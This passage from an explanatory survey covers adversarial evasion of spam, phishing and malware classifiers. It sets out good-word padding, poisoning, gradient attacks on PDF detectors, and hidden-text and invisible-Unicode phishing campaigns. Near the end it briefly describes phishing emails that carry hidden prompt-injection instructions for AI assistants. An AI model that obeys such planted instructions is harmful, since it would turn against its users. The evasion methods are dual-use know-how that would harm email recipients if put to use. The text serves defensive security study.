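log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over its words w of log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)].

Words more common in spam raise the score, and words more common in legitimate email lower it. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each type of email.

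Suppose that half of all email is spam, so the score starts at 0, and that the threshold is also 0. The log-odds in this example are invented:

| Original words | Log-odds | Added words | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | +2.0 | meeting | −1.6 |
| free | +1.5 | Thursday | −1.4 |
| claim | +1.2 | attached | −1.3 |
| account | +0.4 | regards | −1.1 |
| Total | +5.1 | Total | −5.4 |

The original message scores 5.1, which corresponds to a 99.4% probability of spam. Adding the four innocent words lowers the score to −0.3 and the probability to 43%, so the filter delivers the message even though its sales pitch is unchanged.

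This filter uses a single estimate of each word's probability, so despite its name it does not test the Bayesian averaging discussed earlier. Its score is a weighted sum, which makes it a linear classifier with the usual weakness of that type. The independence assumption also helps the spammer. In real email "meeting" and "Thursday" often appear together, so the second word adds little new evidence, but the filter counts it in full.

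A filter's vulnerability also depends on details of its design. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes how to get spam past POPFile, a filter that counted every repetition of a word. With the invented figures, writing "meeting" four times would lower the score to −1.3. SpamBayes and DSPAM ignored repetitions, so this trick would not have worked on them.

### Filtering as a game

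Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In their main tests, the spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for each change, so the spammer does best by making only the changes that get the message through with the smallest loss. If each added word loses one point, the spammer should start with the words the filter most strongly associates with legitimate mail and stop as soon as the message's spam score falls below the threshold.

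They tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed:

| Changes the spammer may make | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that anticipates the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

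The second filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have altered to produce the message it received, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. Biggio and Roli compare this approach to adversarial training. The filter also produced no false alarms when the spammer added words, whereas the ordinary filter produced two. A spammer would rarely send spam without camouflage, so a slightly suspicious message with no camouflage is probably genuine.

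The ordinary filter's failure is more informative than the second filter's success, because the second filter was given the spammer's exact costs and method, while the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. The mailing list may also have made the attack easier, because linguistics terms are unusually clear signs of a legitimate message.

When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and the filter take turns adapting, the two sides never reached a stable outcome. Once spammers overused an innocent word, the retrained filter stopped treating it as innocent. The spammers then dropped the word, and after more retraining it became useful to them again.

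### How many innocent words it takes

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, which they presented in 2005, measured how many added words a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. Both filters used about 290,000 features, mostly words. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages the spammer must first send in brackets:

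| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public word lists | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First innocent words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Most innocent words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered email, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could test words against it. In logistic regression, the word most indicative of legitimate email provided 63% of the shift needed to get a typical spam message through, compared with 13% in naive Bayes. With stronger regularisation, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but logistic regression was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

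Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them, and attacks using lists of common English words needed between 845 and 2,110 added words to work. This fits the view in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that spammers' tricks had "yet to work strongly" against statistical filters. Spammers tried to defeat these filters, but there is little evidence about how often they succeeded, and the most dramatic figures come from simulations.

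Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. Their attacks, which added up to 100 words to a message, reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87% and the amount that logistic regression blocked by more than 99%. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. This result assumes that the spammer has not yet found new words to add, and Lowd and Meek say they "hope" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can adapt.

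Retraining also lets spammers attack a filter through its training data, which is called poisoning rather than evasion. Biggio and Roli cite research in which a filter trained on spam containing innocent words began blocking legitimate email.

### Image spam and malicious PDF files

In 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside images, where text filters could not read them. Biggio and Roli describe how defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, similar to the distortions in CAPTCHAs, which are designed to defeat text recognition while leaving the text readable to people. Defenders then trained classifiers on visual features.

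Around this time, some researchers came to believe nonlinear learners would be safer than linear ones. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files, and they suggested that the kernel's complicated transformation of the inputs protected the detector. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and was too simple to fool a nonlinear one like this.

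Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, used the gradient instead. Their detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a PDF file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing content can corrupt the file. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files, and found the following:

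- The linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.
- The Gaussian support vector machine was harder to fool, but attacks still succeeded.
- Neural networks seemed much more robust, because their gradients were almost zero for many malicious files and the attack stopped after a few steps.

The networks' apparent robustness was an early case of gradient masking. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the attack towards known legitimate files, it evaded the networks far more often. An attacker who had only 100 files and the detector's classifications of them did almost as well as one who knew the whole model.

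The experiment changed keyword counts rather than working files, though Biggio and colleagues argue that producing a file with the changed counts would be straightforward. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Szegedy and colleagues independently discovered adversarial examples in image networks while trying to understand what the networks had learned.

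### What attackers do now

Attackers are still adding innocent words to their emails two decades after Lowd and Meek's study. Antipov (2026) reports findings from Barracuda, an email security company, in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (roughly, "AI mail filter fooled by the same trick as in the 2000s"). Since April 2026, Barracuda has counted more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless words that the formatting hides from the reader. The company says that conventional email gateways can now expose hidden text, while most AI-based filters treat visible and hidden text alike. This is weak evidence that the newer filters are easier to fool, because Barracuda has a commercial interest in the comparison and the report does not include the number of messages that reached anyone.

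Another campaign split up suspicious words instead of adding innocent ones. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe how attackers put invisible characters inside words in emails screened by Microsoft's filters. A person still sees "funding", but a filter looking for that word may find only fragments. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) puts the weekday peak at 2.37 million.

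The trick mostly failed against Microsoft's full system. BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026), a secondary source, says that other layers caught more than 99% of the messages by using sender reputation, links, machine learning and other signals. At the peak, as many as 24,000 messages a day could still have got through.

Some attackers avoid the classifier. *PhishLumos* (2025) found that automated scanners often could not retrieve the phishing content at addresses that human analysts in Japan had verified as phishing between 2023 and 2025. A detector that never receives the page cannot classify it correctly, whichever learner it uses. Other attackers target a weakness that older learners don't have. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails that contain hidden instructions for AI assistants. These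 instructions would have no special effect on a naive Bayes filter or a decision tree.

Many of these changes are small only to the victim. Image experiments limit the change to the model's input, but a phisher needs only a message that still deceives its reader, and can hide whole paragraphs from that reader. Adding nine words, out of 290,000 features, is a small change by the ℓ0 norm, but adding hundreds of hidden words to a short email is not. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as close as possible to the original, since a real attacker would rather make the detector confidently wrong than barely wrong.

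### Whether attackers calculate their changes

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) brought together researchers and security companies to compare academic attacks with real ones. According to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see these detectors' gradients and usually cannot query them, so simple changes made blindly are more practical.

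This evidence is limited because researchers cannot tell from an altered email how its author chose the alterations. Security companies also mostly study attacks that someone noticed, so a calculated attack that worked would be the least likely to appear in their records. An attacker can also calculate changes without the detector's gradients by training a substitute, as Papernot and colleagues did against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could replace the paper's gradient-based search with a similar one that tries random changes and keeps the best. Cruder methods are still the likelier explanation for most known cases, since they take little effort and are visibly common.

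### Comparing learners on the same detection task

Field reports rarely identify which learner an attacker defeated, and deployed systems combine several learners with fixed rules, so a fair comparison still requires an experiment. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) trained four learners on 11,055 websites described by 30 features and assigned a cost to each change an attacker might make. Changes to a page's appearance or address cost one or two units because an attacker can make them within days, while faking a long-established domain or steady traffic costs four or eight. Most phishing campaigns last less than three days, so attackers have little time for the higher-cost changes.

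An exact search then found the cheapest successful evasion for 300 phishing sites that all four learners had detected:

| Learner | Accuracy on unaltered sites (%) | Median cost of evasion | Share of changes made to the three most-changed features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7 | 2 | 96 |
| Random forest | 95.0 | 2 | 84 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3 | 2 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 96.5 | 2 | 82 |

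Allagan and colleagues conclude that the features determine robustness more than the learner does. They support this with a proof that if a single low-cost change evades detection for at least half of the sites, the median evasion cost cannot exceed the cost of that change. The proof nearly restates its assumption, which might not hold for a learner that relied less on the features that are easy to change. The experiment is better evidence, because the search was exact and the same for every learner. But the costs are estimates in whole units, so a shared median of 2 could hide moderate differences between learners. The comparison also did not include a neural network.
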